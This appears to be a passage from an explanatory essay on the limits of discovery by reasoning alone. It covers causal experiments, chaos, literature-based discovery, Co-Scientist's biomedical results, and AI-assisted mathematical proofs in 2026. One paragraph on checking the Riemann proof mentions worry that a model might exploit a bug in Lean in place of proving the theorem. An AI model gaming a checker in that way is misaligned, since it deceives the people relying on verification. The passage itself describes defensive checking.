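Seven experiments can be enough if the experimenter gives each of the 100 variables a different seven-digit number made of 0s and 1s. The first experiment randomly sets the value of every variable whose first digit is 1. The second experiment uses the second digit, and so on. Any two of the numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment sets one and leaves the other alone. The seven experiments also include the second test that each pair needs, as long as no variable has the number 1111111, because the experimenter would never leave that variable alone.

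So a good reasoner could save many experiments by planning them well, but could not reduce the number from seven to zero. The savings also depend on being able to set many variables at once. For the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes in a human cell, the formulas give 19,999 experiments if only one gene can be set at a time, and 15 if any number can. But nobody can set thousands of genes independently at random in the same cell, and genes regulate each other in loops, which the formulas assume does not happen.

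*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) criticises worst-case counts of this kind for relying on idealised conditions. It studies typical networks, with experiments on single variables chosen at random, and allows for hidden common causes. In large, densely connected networks, the share of links whose direction remains unknown shrinks towards zero. In sparse networks, that share need not shrink, though it becomes more predictable. Partial knowledge of a large system may therefore require fewer experiments than the worst case suggests, though it still requires some.

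Even experiments leave some questions open. Suppose half the patients who take a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. In an example with the same structure, Ibeling and Icard show that the two possibilities give identical results in every experiment of this kind. To tell which is true, a doctor would need other information, such as a blood test that distinguished the two groups.

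### Chaos

A reasoner who knows the right law and all the causes may still be unable to predict what will happen. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of everything in the universe, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that nobody can know the positions exactly, and that in a chaotic system even a tiny error grows exponentially:

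error after time t ≈ initial error × e^(λt)

where λ measures how quickly the error grows.

Pinball is a simple example. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of

5¹² ≈ 244 million

which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a bumper. Better measurements help surprisingly little. Someone who knew the ball's position to within a millimetre could predict about two bounces. Measuring it ten million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, would add only ten more.

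Newton's law of gravity is enough to describe three bodies orbiting each other, but *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023) reports that some such systems would stay unpredictable even if astronomers knew the positions to within the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists doubt that distance has its ordinary meaning below that scale.

However, people can easily put the limit in the wrong place. Meteorologists have long thought that they could not forecast the weather in detail beyond about two weeks, and Heninger and Johnson say that simulations become useless after about 10 days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes AI forecasts that stayed accurate for at least 33 days. These were forecasts of past weather, and the researchers had adjusted the starting conditions to improve them. The results show that suitable starting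 conditions exist, but not how to find them in advance. The AI models may also make the atmosphere seem more predictable than it is, since one of them failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors in a 2023 test. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines whether behaviour like this is a feature of accurate AI weather models or a bug.

A reasoner can still predict a lot about a chaotic system. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than in January. Many chaotic systems have stable averages like this, though Heninger and Johnson point out that in some the averages drift unpredictably.

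A person can sometimes control a system without being able to predict it. A good pinball player can't say where the ball will be after 12 bounces, but keeps it in play by watching it and using the flippers. AI Impacts, the research group that published both of Heninger's pieces, accepts that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable. But controlling a chaotic system requires a way to act on it, and usually a way to observe it, so this is less help to a reasoner with no access to the system. A designer can also avoid chaos, as with clocks and bridges, which are predictable largely because people built them to be.

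### Calculations without a shortcut

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has described an obstacle to prediction that, unlike chaos, remains even when a reasoner knows the starting point and the rules perfectly. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through every step. By contrast, astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse a century ahead without following the Moon hour by hour.

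Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule decides each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its neighbours. Some very simple rules produce patterns that look random. *Can AI Solve Science?* describes an experiment in which Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of one automaton. He then gave it the first part of new patterns and had it predict the rest. It did well where the pattern was simple, but usually got the details wrong where the pattern was complicated.

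The experiment is weak evidence about AI in general, since it tested one fairly small network, and a system that can write programs could run the rule. Wolfram's broader claim, that irreducibility is common in nature, rests on a principle he proposed but has not proved for physical systems. He also says that every irreducible system contains pockets where shortcuts exist, and that scientists have mostly worked in them. People generally find out case by case whether a new drug or engine falls inside such a pocket.

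Where there is no shortcut, a reasoning system can still simulate the process step by step. This takes a fraction of a second for an automaton, but for a physical process it may take far longer than the process itself. No computer can simulate all the electrons in a flask of reacting chemicals in real time without approximations. In such a case, the fastest way to find out what happens is to do the experiment.

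## How much undiscovered knowledge lies in what is already published?

Sometimes researchers have already done all the experiments needed to answer a question, but nobody has read the results together. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge". A reasoning system with the published record but no laboratory ought to be at its best here, because it can read papers from thousands of specialities, which no person has time to do.

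### Fish oil and cold fingers

If one set of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C, then A may affect C, even if nobody has written about A and C together. Swanson's first example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. He started with the disease, C. Some of the roughly 2,000 papers about it reported that patients' blood was unusually thick, that their platelets (cell fragments that form clots) clumped too easily, or that their vessels narrowed too readily. These were the Bs.
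2. He looked for something that pushed the Bs the other way. Among about 1,000 papers on fish oil, A, some reported that it made blood flow more easily, made platelets less likely to clump and helped vessels relax.
3. He checked whether anybody had connected A with C. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other, and he found none that suggested fish oil for Raynaud's.
4. He proposed that fish oil might help.

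The conclusion does not necessarily follow, because fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter. Published links can also be wrong. If each of two independent links has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested fish oil on 32 patients and published the full results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers exposed the patients' hands to cold and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, the cold no longer set off an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil.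 The researchers found no such benefit in patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

In a letter to an information science journal, Swanson wrote that the trial supported his main point about unconnected literatures, but the support is weak. The researchers reported the difference between 5 of 11 and 1 of 9 as borderline significant. By a simple count, if fish oil had no effect, at least five of those six patients would still be in the fish-oil group by chance about 12% of the time. Kremer had also published on fish oil for rheumatoid arthritis in 1985, so the Albany team may well have had the idea without Swanson.

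In 1988 Swanson used the same method to suggest magnesium for migraine, citing 11 indirect links. Two trials published in 1996 had conflicting results. In one, with 81 patients, attack frequency fell 42% on magnesium and 16% on a placebo. In the other, 10 of 35 patients improved on magnesium and 10 of 34 on a placebo.

The hardest part of the method is choosing which links to pursue. The US National Library of Medicine sorts medical papers under about 30,000 subject headings, which make about 450 million possible pairs. A great many of those pairs share some B, but most that do probably won't yield a discovery. Swanson relied on his own judgement to pick a good one. A reasoning system could examine far more pairs, but it would still have to rank them, and somebody would have to test the highest-ranked ones.

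### How quickly do scientists use an idea?

If scientists usually take up an idea soon after its ingredients exist, there should be few cases like Swanson's left to find. The best evidence that they do is that people often make the same discovery independently. While Le Verrier was calculating the position of Neptune, John Couch Adams was doing much the same in England. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They argued that such advances become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts.

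In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 cases, studied with Elinor Barber, in which scientists had made the same discovery independently. Modern research has many such cases too. In a survey the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, more than 60% of about 1,700 academic scientists said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. More recently, Michaël Bikard wrote a program that looks for papers other scientists habitually cite together, a sign that the papers report the same finding. It found 578 recent simultaneous discoveries.

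But many of Merton's "simultaneous" discoveries were made years apart. Only about 20% of his cases involved discoveries within a year of each other, while in 34% the gap was ten years or more. In that third of cases, the idea could have been found at least a decade before the last person found it, and that person apparently didn't know that somebody else already had.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that chance alone would produce a lot of duplicates. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching for an apple at random on a tree with 1,000 apples. The chance that exactly k of them reach for a particular apple is about

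1 / (e × k!)

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k (or 1, if k is 0). Merton's counts are close to what this predicts.

| People who found it | Price's apples | Merton's discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

In this model, simultaneous discovery can be common even when 37% of the apples stay on the tree. That figure shouldn't be taken as a measurement, because historians notice only some duplicates and an apple that nobody picks this year may be picked next year. The bottom row also shows that some ideas are much easier to find than others, and the difficult ones are more likely to be left.

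A more basic reason not to infer much from simultaneous discoveries is that they mostly happen when several people are working on a problem their whole field knows about, as astronomers were with Uranus. We can learn little from them about the kind of connection Swanson was looking for, between two fields whose members never read each other's papers.

### Papers and inventions that waited

Scientists sometimes ignore a paper for decades and then start citing it heavily. By a strict definition this is very rare. In 2004 Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield reported that only 60 of about 450,000 papers from 1980, or 1.3 in every 10,000, had gone almost uncited for years and then become highly cited. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues examined 22 million papers and found no clear line between these "sleeping beauties" and ordinary papers. Long delays were less exceptional in their data than earlier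 studies had suggested.

Citations are a crude guide to whether people are using an idea. One of Ke's leading examples is a 1901 paper by Karl Pearson on a way of summarising data with many variables. Its citations took off around 2002, but statisticians had been using the method for decades and citing later work. A larger error leads these studies to undercount neglected work, because they can only count papers that somebody eventually noticed. Citation counts can't distinguish a valuable paper that is still overlooked from one that deserves to be ignored.

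The best-known neglected paper, Gregor Mendel's on heredity in peas, could support either side. Biologists largely ignored it from 1866 until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns independently reached similar results and found that Mendel had published his first.

A fourth-century recipe helped Tu Youyou's team in Beijing find the malaria drug artemisinin in the early 1970s. The team was screening traditional Chinese remedies, and extracts of sweet wormwood had given inconsistent results. Tu then reread the recipe, which said to soak the plant in water and wring out the juice. Herbalists usually boiled their remedies, so the recipe made her suspect that heat was destroying the active ingredient. An extract made at a lower temperature cleared the parasites from infected mice. The recipe had been available for about 1,600 years, but Tu saw its importance because she had just seen the hot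 extracts fail.

Some inventions also seem to have come very late. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which lets one weaver make wide cloth quickly. It needed little more than wood and cord, and people had been weaving for thousands of years. René Laennec made the first stethoscope in 1816 by rolling up some paper. There is no good count of late inventions, partly because it is hard to tell when each first became possible. A bicycle looks simple, but a useful one needs smooth roads and cheap, precise metal parts. Other inventions may have been possible for centuries without anyone particularly wanting them.

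All this suggests that the published record contains many unused ideas, but we can't tell from it how many. Even in a field as busy as chemistry, nobody noticed for decades that magnesium diboride was a superconductor.

### How much of the superbug answer was in print?

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist is the most publicised recent attempt to find such ideas with AI. In two days, it matched José Penadés's unpublished hypothesis about superbugs, though much of the answer was already public. His team had been thinking about the question for over ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*.

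Penadés's team studies pieces of DNA, here called islands, that can carry antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another. An island travels inside a protein shell, which needs a tail to get the DNA into a bacterium. The islands take their tails from phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's tail normally fits only one species or strain. Yet the team had found nearly identical islands in different species, including one island in seven species.

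The solution is that phage-inducible chromosomal islands use tails from many different phages. But the team's own paper from January 2023, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues' *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, had described how these islands make their own shells and take only the tails from phages. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* reports that Co-Scientist was working with this paper. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) describes the input as the team's research question, introduction and list of references. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, call the input "only minimal background information", which seems to understate it a little.

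Co-Scientist still had to get from the idea that islands steal tails to the idea that they steal them from phages of other species. This was a real inference that the experts had been slow to make. According to Kowatek, they had assumed that an island could only use tails from a phage in the same cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded partly because it did not share that assumption. But some of the ten years went into the results that the team published in 2023, so it is misleading to compare the whole decade with Co-Scientist's two days. The comparison also covers only one question. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing in London, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised an AI could combine existing information to create new knowledge, and called Google's study more of a showcase.

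The team's experiments added much that the hypothesis alone could not. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, first tried to transfer two islands between species and saw no transfer. On its own, that result would have counted against the right answer. Electron microscope images then showed why one of the islands had failed. The phage that activates it has short tails of the wrong type, so the bacteria were releasing tailless shells full of DNA, each about 45 nanometres wide. The team mixed these shells with loose tails from phages of another species. The shells and tails joined outside the cell, and the combined particles could carry the island into new species.

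There was no finished experiment to compare with the other four of Co-Scientist's top five explanations. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) says that some of these four opened new lines of research in the laboratories involved.

### Two out of three for liver fibrosis

Co-Scientist also did better than Gary Peltz at choosing treatments to test for liver fibrosis, but the comparison was very small. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of the experiment. Peltz's group asked Co-Scientist about one type of cause of the disease, changes in the chemical controls that switch genes on and off. Co-Scientist suggested three targets in the cell, and Peltz chose two others from the literature.

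| Target | Chosen by | Compounds tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | 1 (vorinostat) | Blocked fibrosis |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | All three blocked fibrosis |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | No benefit, and toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | No benefit |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | No benefit |

The "three drugs" in popular accounts were three targets, which the team tested with five compounds. They used tiny clusters of human liver cells and measured more than 30 clusters per treatment in each of at least three batches, so the results for each compound are fairly reliable. But the comparison between Co-Scientist and Peltz still covers only five targets, three chosen by Co-Scientist and two by Peltz. If two of the five were going to work and each was equally likely to be one of them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time.

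Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) says that one of the successful drugs had been linked to the disease in only "a handful of papers". However, Ning Ding and colleagues had explicitly linked BRD4 to the disease in 2015, when they published evidence that it is a target for treating liver fibrosis. One of the compounds they used, JQ1, was among the three that Peltz's group later tested. Co-Scientist chose a good target in BRD4, but it did not discover the link. Guan and colleagues also warn that many treatments for liver fibrosis have looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in patients.

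Co-Scientist may do better when it stays near what is already known, but its results for leukaemia are too close and too few to establish this. Gottweis and colleagues gave cancer specialists its 30 highest-ranked suggestions of existing drugs. The specialists chose five to test on leukaemia cells, and three slowed the cells' growth. The researchers then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Specialists picked three of these, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at an eighteenth of the dose needed for non-leukaemia cells. But two of the other three leukaemia types needed roughly five and ten times the dose that affected the non-leukaemia cells, so KIRA6 would be no use as a treatment for them.

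### What the record leaves out

Gottweis and colleagues list two gaps in the literature Co-Scientist uses. It relies on open-access papers, so it can miss important work behind paywalls, and it has access to very few negative results. Publishers could fix the first gap, but the second is worse because most negative results never reach a journal.

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal reports of antidepressant trials with the files of the US drug regulator, which had records of 74 trials. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and researchers had published all but one of these. Of the other 36, researchers had published three as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and had left 22 unpublished. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulator considered only 51% of all the trials positive. Greater intelligence might have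 made a reader of the journals suspicious, but would not otherwise have helped much.

Most laboratory notebooks are never published, but the failed experiments they record are also useful for planning new ones. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues, mostly at Haverford College in Pennsylvania, trained a program on nearly 4,000 reactions from their laboratory's notebooks, including failed ones. The program then chose conditions for making new crystals, and 89% of those reactions succeeded, compared with 78% when the chemists chose the conditions.

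Raw data are almost as hard to get. A paper usually contains averages and a few graphs, which may not be enough to answer a different question. In 2022 Mirko Gabelica and colleagues requested data for 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request. They received data for 122, or about 7%. A reasoning system that emailed such requests would probably not do much better.

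Some of the knowledge needed to repeat an experiment is tacit and missing from published papers. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None managed it from published papers alone, and the ones that succeeded had all been in touch with someone who already had a working laser. Decades later, two experienced breast-tissue laboratories, in Berkeley and Boston, spent more than a year trying to find out why the same procedure gave them different results. They traced the difference to how they mixed the tissue, which one laboratory stirred briskly and the other rocked gently.

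People can write some of this knowledge down. Google DeepMind describes "skills", often simple text files, in which scientists tell an AI agent how to carry out a task, and suggests that laboratories give agents secure access to their old notebooks. That would help with the failed experiments and with anything scientists are aware that they know. It would not have helped with the breast tissue, because neither laboratory knew that the way it stirred mattered.

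## What have AI systems discovered without a laboratory?

A mathematician can check a complete proof without needing anyone's raw data or laboratory skills, so an AI system without a laboratory is at less of a disadvantage in mathematics than in any other science. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open questions in mathematics and several of those in theoretical computer science, which studies how much computation different problems require.

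| Date in 2026 | Result | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart is false | An OpenAI model |
| July | The Jacobian conjecture, about which systems of polynomial equations can be run backwards, is false | Levent Alpöge with Claude |
| 8 September | The standard equations for the flow of fluids can break down | OpenAI |
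| 6 October | The Unique Games Conjecture, about problems that are hard to solve even approximately, is true | OpenAI |
| 6 November | The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about quantum computers, is true | Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers, is true | Levent Alpöge with Claude |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP, a simpler relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem, is true | Anthropic, then OpenAI on the same day |
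| 24 November | The exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 | OpenAI |
| 4 December | Exotic four-dimensional spheres exist | OpenAI |

The list is far from complete, since OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October alone. The May and July results were disproofs, and one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Nine outside mathematicians helped OpenAI verify the May disproof. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians independently verified the July one. Most of the later results are long proofs, which are much harder to check by hand.

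### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are below any number x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the errors in such estimates to the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Riemann's hypothesis was that wherever the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood cases, the real part of s is exactly 1/2. If that is true, then for any x above 2,657 the estimate of the number of primes is wrong by less than

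√x × ln(x) / 8π

For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The hypothesis implies that the estimate is within 1.1 million of the true number, and the actual error is about 38,000.

Before 2026, computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function without finding an exception to the Riemann hypothesis. Physicists accept laws on much less evidence, but mathematicians wanted a proof, because a single exception further out would have made the hypothesis false.

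Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, released a proof on 20 November that also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of functions. Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a simpler version of the problem. Claude, Anthropic's AI, then worked out much of the technical argument, some of it in areas Alpöge did not know well. So the inputs were the published mathematics of several fields and a human expert's idea of where to begin.

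In August, Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but had unintentionally found a smaller new result about the zeta function while trying. The full proof came about three months later.

### Checking 17 million lines

Nobody could have refereed the proof in the usual way. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge published it before he had mastered all the mathematics in it. Volunteers instead checked it by computer within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had to establish:

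1. The formal statement had to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code had to compile without errors, which dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that Alpöge's code proved had to be exactly the one in Mathlib, and not a weaker one with the same name. Two independent programs compared them.
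4. Every step had to follow from earlier ones. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

The volunteers used several checkers because any one might contain a bug. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in software like this. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug in Lean instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen a model do so unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The new checker was one of the programs that approved Alpöge's proof.

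Only the first of the four conditions depends on human judgement. A computer can't check whether a formal statement captures the question people meant to ask, just as an engineer can't learn from a simulation whether its equations describe the real machine. This was a small problem for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is a few lines long and experts had already agreed on it. It would be a larger problem for a new theory whose central concepts nobody had defined before.

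Knowing that a proof is correct is also different from understanding it. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than 0.5% of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that is meant to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical language. It still assumes 13 of the main steps, because nobody has yet rewritten their proofs in a form people can follow.

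### Limits on computers

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns when a quantum computer could be enormously faster than an ordinary one. The best-known quantum speedups exploit a hidden pattern in the input. Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring large numbers, for instance, finds how often a pattern repeats. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether such speedups are also possible on random data, which almost never contains a pattern of this kind. They showed that the answer is no if a certain claim about polynomials is true. The argument goes roughly like this:

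1. If a quantum program reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. A program that reads little therefore has a polynomial of low degree.
2. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies substantially between inputs, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it.
3. An ordinary program can read that bit, work out what remains of the polynomial and repeat the process. After a fairly small number of reads, the answer hardly depends on the bits it hasn't read, so it can answer correctly for most inputs.

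The second step was missing. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) describes how Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used its own research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, to supply it. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to Swayne's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The proof has a complete Lean version, and human experts have worked through and understood it. Aaronson points out in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that the proof rules out speedups most experts already doubted and does not change how anyone builds a quantum computer.

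Matrix multiplication is closer to everyday computing. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications, so doubling n takes eight times as much work. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method whose work grows as n to the power of about 2.81. OpenAI's October results included a method with an exponent of 9/4, so doubling n takes only about 4.8 times as much work. In November OpenAI also proved that no method can have a lower exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) says the proof of a lower limit shocked him more than the number, because he had expected any such proof to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP. The new method may still be impractical. Earlier record-breaking methods had such large overheads that they were faster only for tables too big for any real computer.

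The third result compares two very similar formulas. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large tables, a well-known shortcut makes the determinant quick to calculate, but nobody has found one for the permanent. VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s, implies that no comparable shortcut exists. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes, Anthropic proved that any calculation of the permanent built from additions and multiplications needs at least about

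e^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

steps, where c is some positive constant. This grows faster than any fixed power of n, though far more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes.

Apart from the faster multiplication method, these theorems mostly describe what computers cannot do. They are major discoveries, but proving that a calculation is slow does not help anyone build something new.

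### Fluids, gluons and four-dimensional spheres

Some of the new mathematics is about equations that physicists and engineers use. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water and air flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI announced its solution in September. Its proof shows that, under a suitable outside force, the fluid's speed in the equations can become infinite within a finite time. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate that followed over how much credit belongs to people and how much to machines.

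In November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, proved that this can happen without an outside force. Tao (2026) outlines their strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that the equations have an exact solution close to it.

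Real water never reaches infinite speed. The equations treat water as perfectly continuous, so they become inaccurate at the scale of molecules. The proofs therefore establish a property of the equations. Engineers who want to know how turbulent air will behave around a new wing still have to simulate or measure the flow.

AI models have helped produce a similar result in particle physics. Gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, can spin in one of two directions relative to their motion. Physicists had generally believed that one type of gluon interaction, in which a single gluon spins the opposite way to all the others, has zero probability in the simplest approximation. In early 2026 Alfredo Guevara, Andrew Strominger and colleagues reported an exception. They had worked out the formulas by hand for up to six gluons, but these quickly became very complicated. OpenAI's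 GPT-5.2 simplified them and guessed a pattern for any number of gluons, and another OpenAI model then proved it in about 12 hours. The physicists checked the answer against standard equations. They did not need an accelerator, because the result follows from a theory of gluons that experimenters have tested for decades.

The newest result is the furthest from any application. Topologists treat two shapes as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing, and a stricter rule also forbids creases. In 1956 John Milnor found seven-dimensional shapes that match an ordinary sphere under the first rule but not the second. Nobody knew whether such shapes exist in four dimensions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model has constructed some, and that the main result has a Lean proof.

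### Could an AI have found general relativity?

In all these cases, people had chosen the question and the AI had access to modern knowledge. Some researchers want to test whether an AI can solve a famous problem when the answer is hidden from it. Early in 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed giving a system all the knowledge available before 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Benrimoh and colleagues have proposed a similar test.

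The date makes the test easier than it may sound, because special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and the problem with Mercury's orbit were all in print by then. Einstein had also published the principle of equivalence in 1907, so the system would not have to think of what people usually regard as his greatest leap. It would still have to connect gravity with geometry, find the right equations and reject the wrong ones.

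It may also be hard to say whether a system has passed. Einstein wrote down nearly correct equations in 1912 and rejected them. In 1915 he chose one set and used it to explain Mercury's orbit, and an AI that listed the right equations among 50 candidates would not have matched that. The researchers would also have to keep later knowledge out of the training texts and the questions. A modern edition of an old book may have a revealing footnote, and a person who writes the questions already knows the answer and may hint at it.

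Michael Hla tried a harder version on a small scale, training a language model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. Hla then described the results of landmark experiments and asked the model to explain them. It sometimes answered that light consists of definite amounts of energy, and it suggested that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. Hla thought the model was too small for meaningful reasoning but saw glimpses of intuition in such answers.

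These glimpses are weak evidence that the model could have made the discoveries. Physicists in 1900 had to pick out the important experiments from many unimportant ones, and Hla had already done that for the model in the prompts. A suggestion that light comes in fixed amounts also falls well short of Einstein's 1905 paper, which gave a formula that Millikan could test.

The model's failures are even less informative. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it took about

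(175 × 300) / (3.3 × 22) ≈ 720

times as much computation as Hla's model, and even GPT-3 was poor at physics problems. If a model can't answer an ordinary exam question from 1895, its failure to discover relativity reveals nothing about what a more capable system could do with the same texts. Anyone repeating the experiment could give the model such questions first. Building a much more capable one will be difficult, though, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on.

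### Worlds with invented laws

Another way to stop a model from answering from memory is to invent the physics. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave three leading models descriptions of what happens in worlds with different physical laws. One world obeys F = mv, so a force gives an object a speed instead of an acceleration, and the object stops as soon as the force does. The second follows Aristotle's physics, and the third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics. Each description used 10 to 12 everyday observations and no modern physics terms.

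The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each had to find rules that explained the observations, restate them precisely enough for someone else to use, predict what would happen in new situations, and finally look for mistakes in its own work. Each stage was a new session in which the model saw only its earlier written answers. Two language models marked the results, and a person settled the larger disagreements.

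The models passed 6 of 15 trials in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World they almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. A similar error could occur in the F = mv world, where a cart pushed from rest by a constant force goes twice as far if the push lasts twice as long. In our world, without friction, it would go four times as far. A model that used ordinary physics would correctly predict that the cart goes further, but get the distance wrong.

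The pass rates somewhat understate how well the models did at each task, because a model had to succeed at all of the first three stages to pass. A model with a 74% chance of success at each stage would pass only about 40% of the time (0.74³). Fifteen trials are also too few for a precise estimate. A model with an 18% chance of passing would still fail all 15 about 5% of the time. All three companies have since released stronger models.

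The models were particularly bad at reviewing their own work. In every world, when a trial contained an error, the model reported no error at least two-thirds of the time. In mathematics, Lean would have caught a mistake that the model missed. A theorist without a laboratory has no such program to check a new law of physics, and can only compare the law with existing data and look for contradictions.

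NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, lets models run simulated experiments in worlds with altered physical laws. The best models found many of the simpler laws, but did much worse as the systems became more complicated or the measurements noisier. Letting the stronger models run code sometimes made their answers worse, because they settled too early on a formula that fitted fairly well.

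### Can AI invent a new principle?

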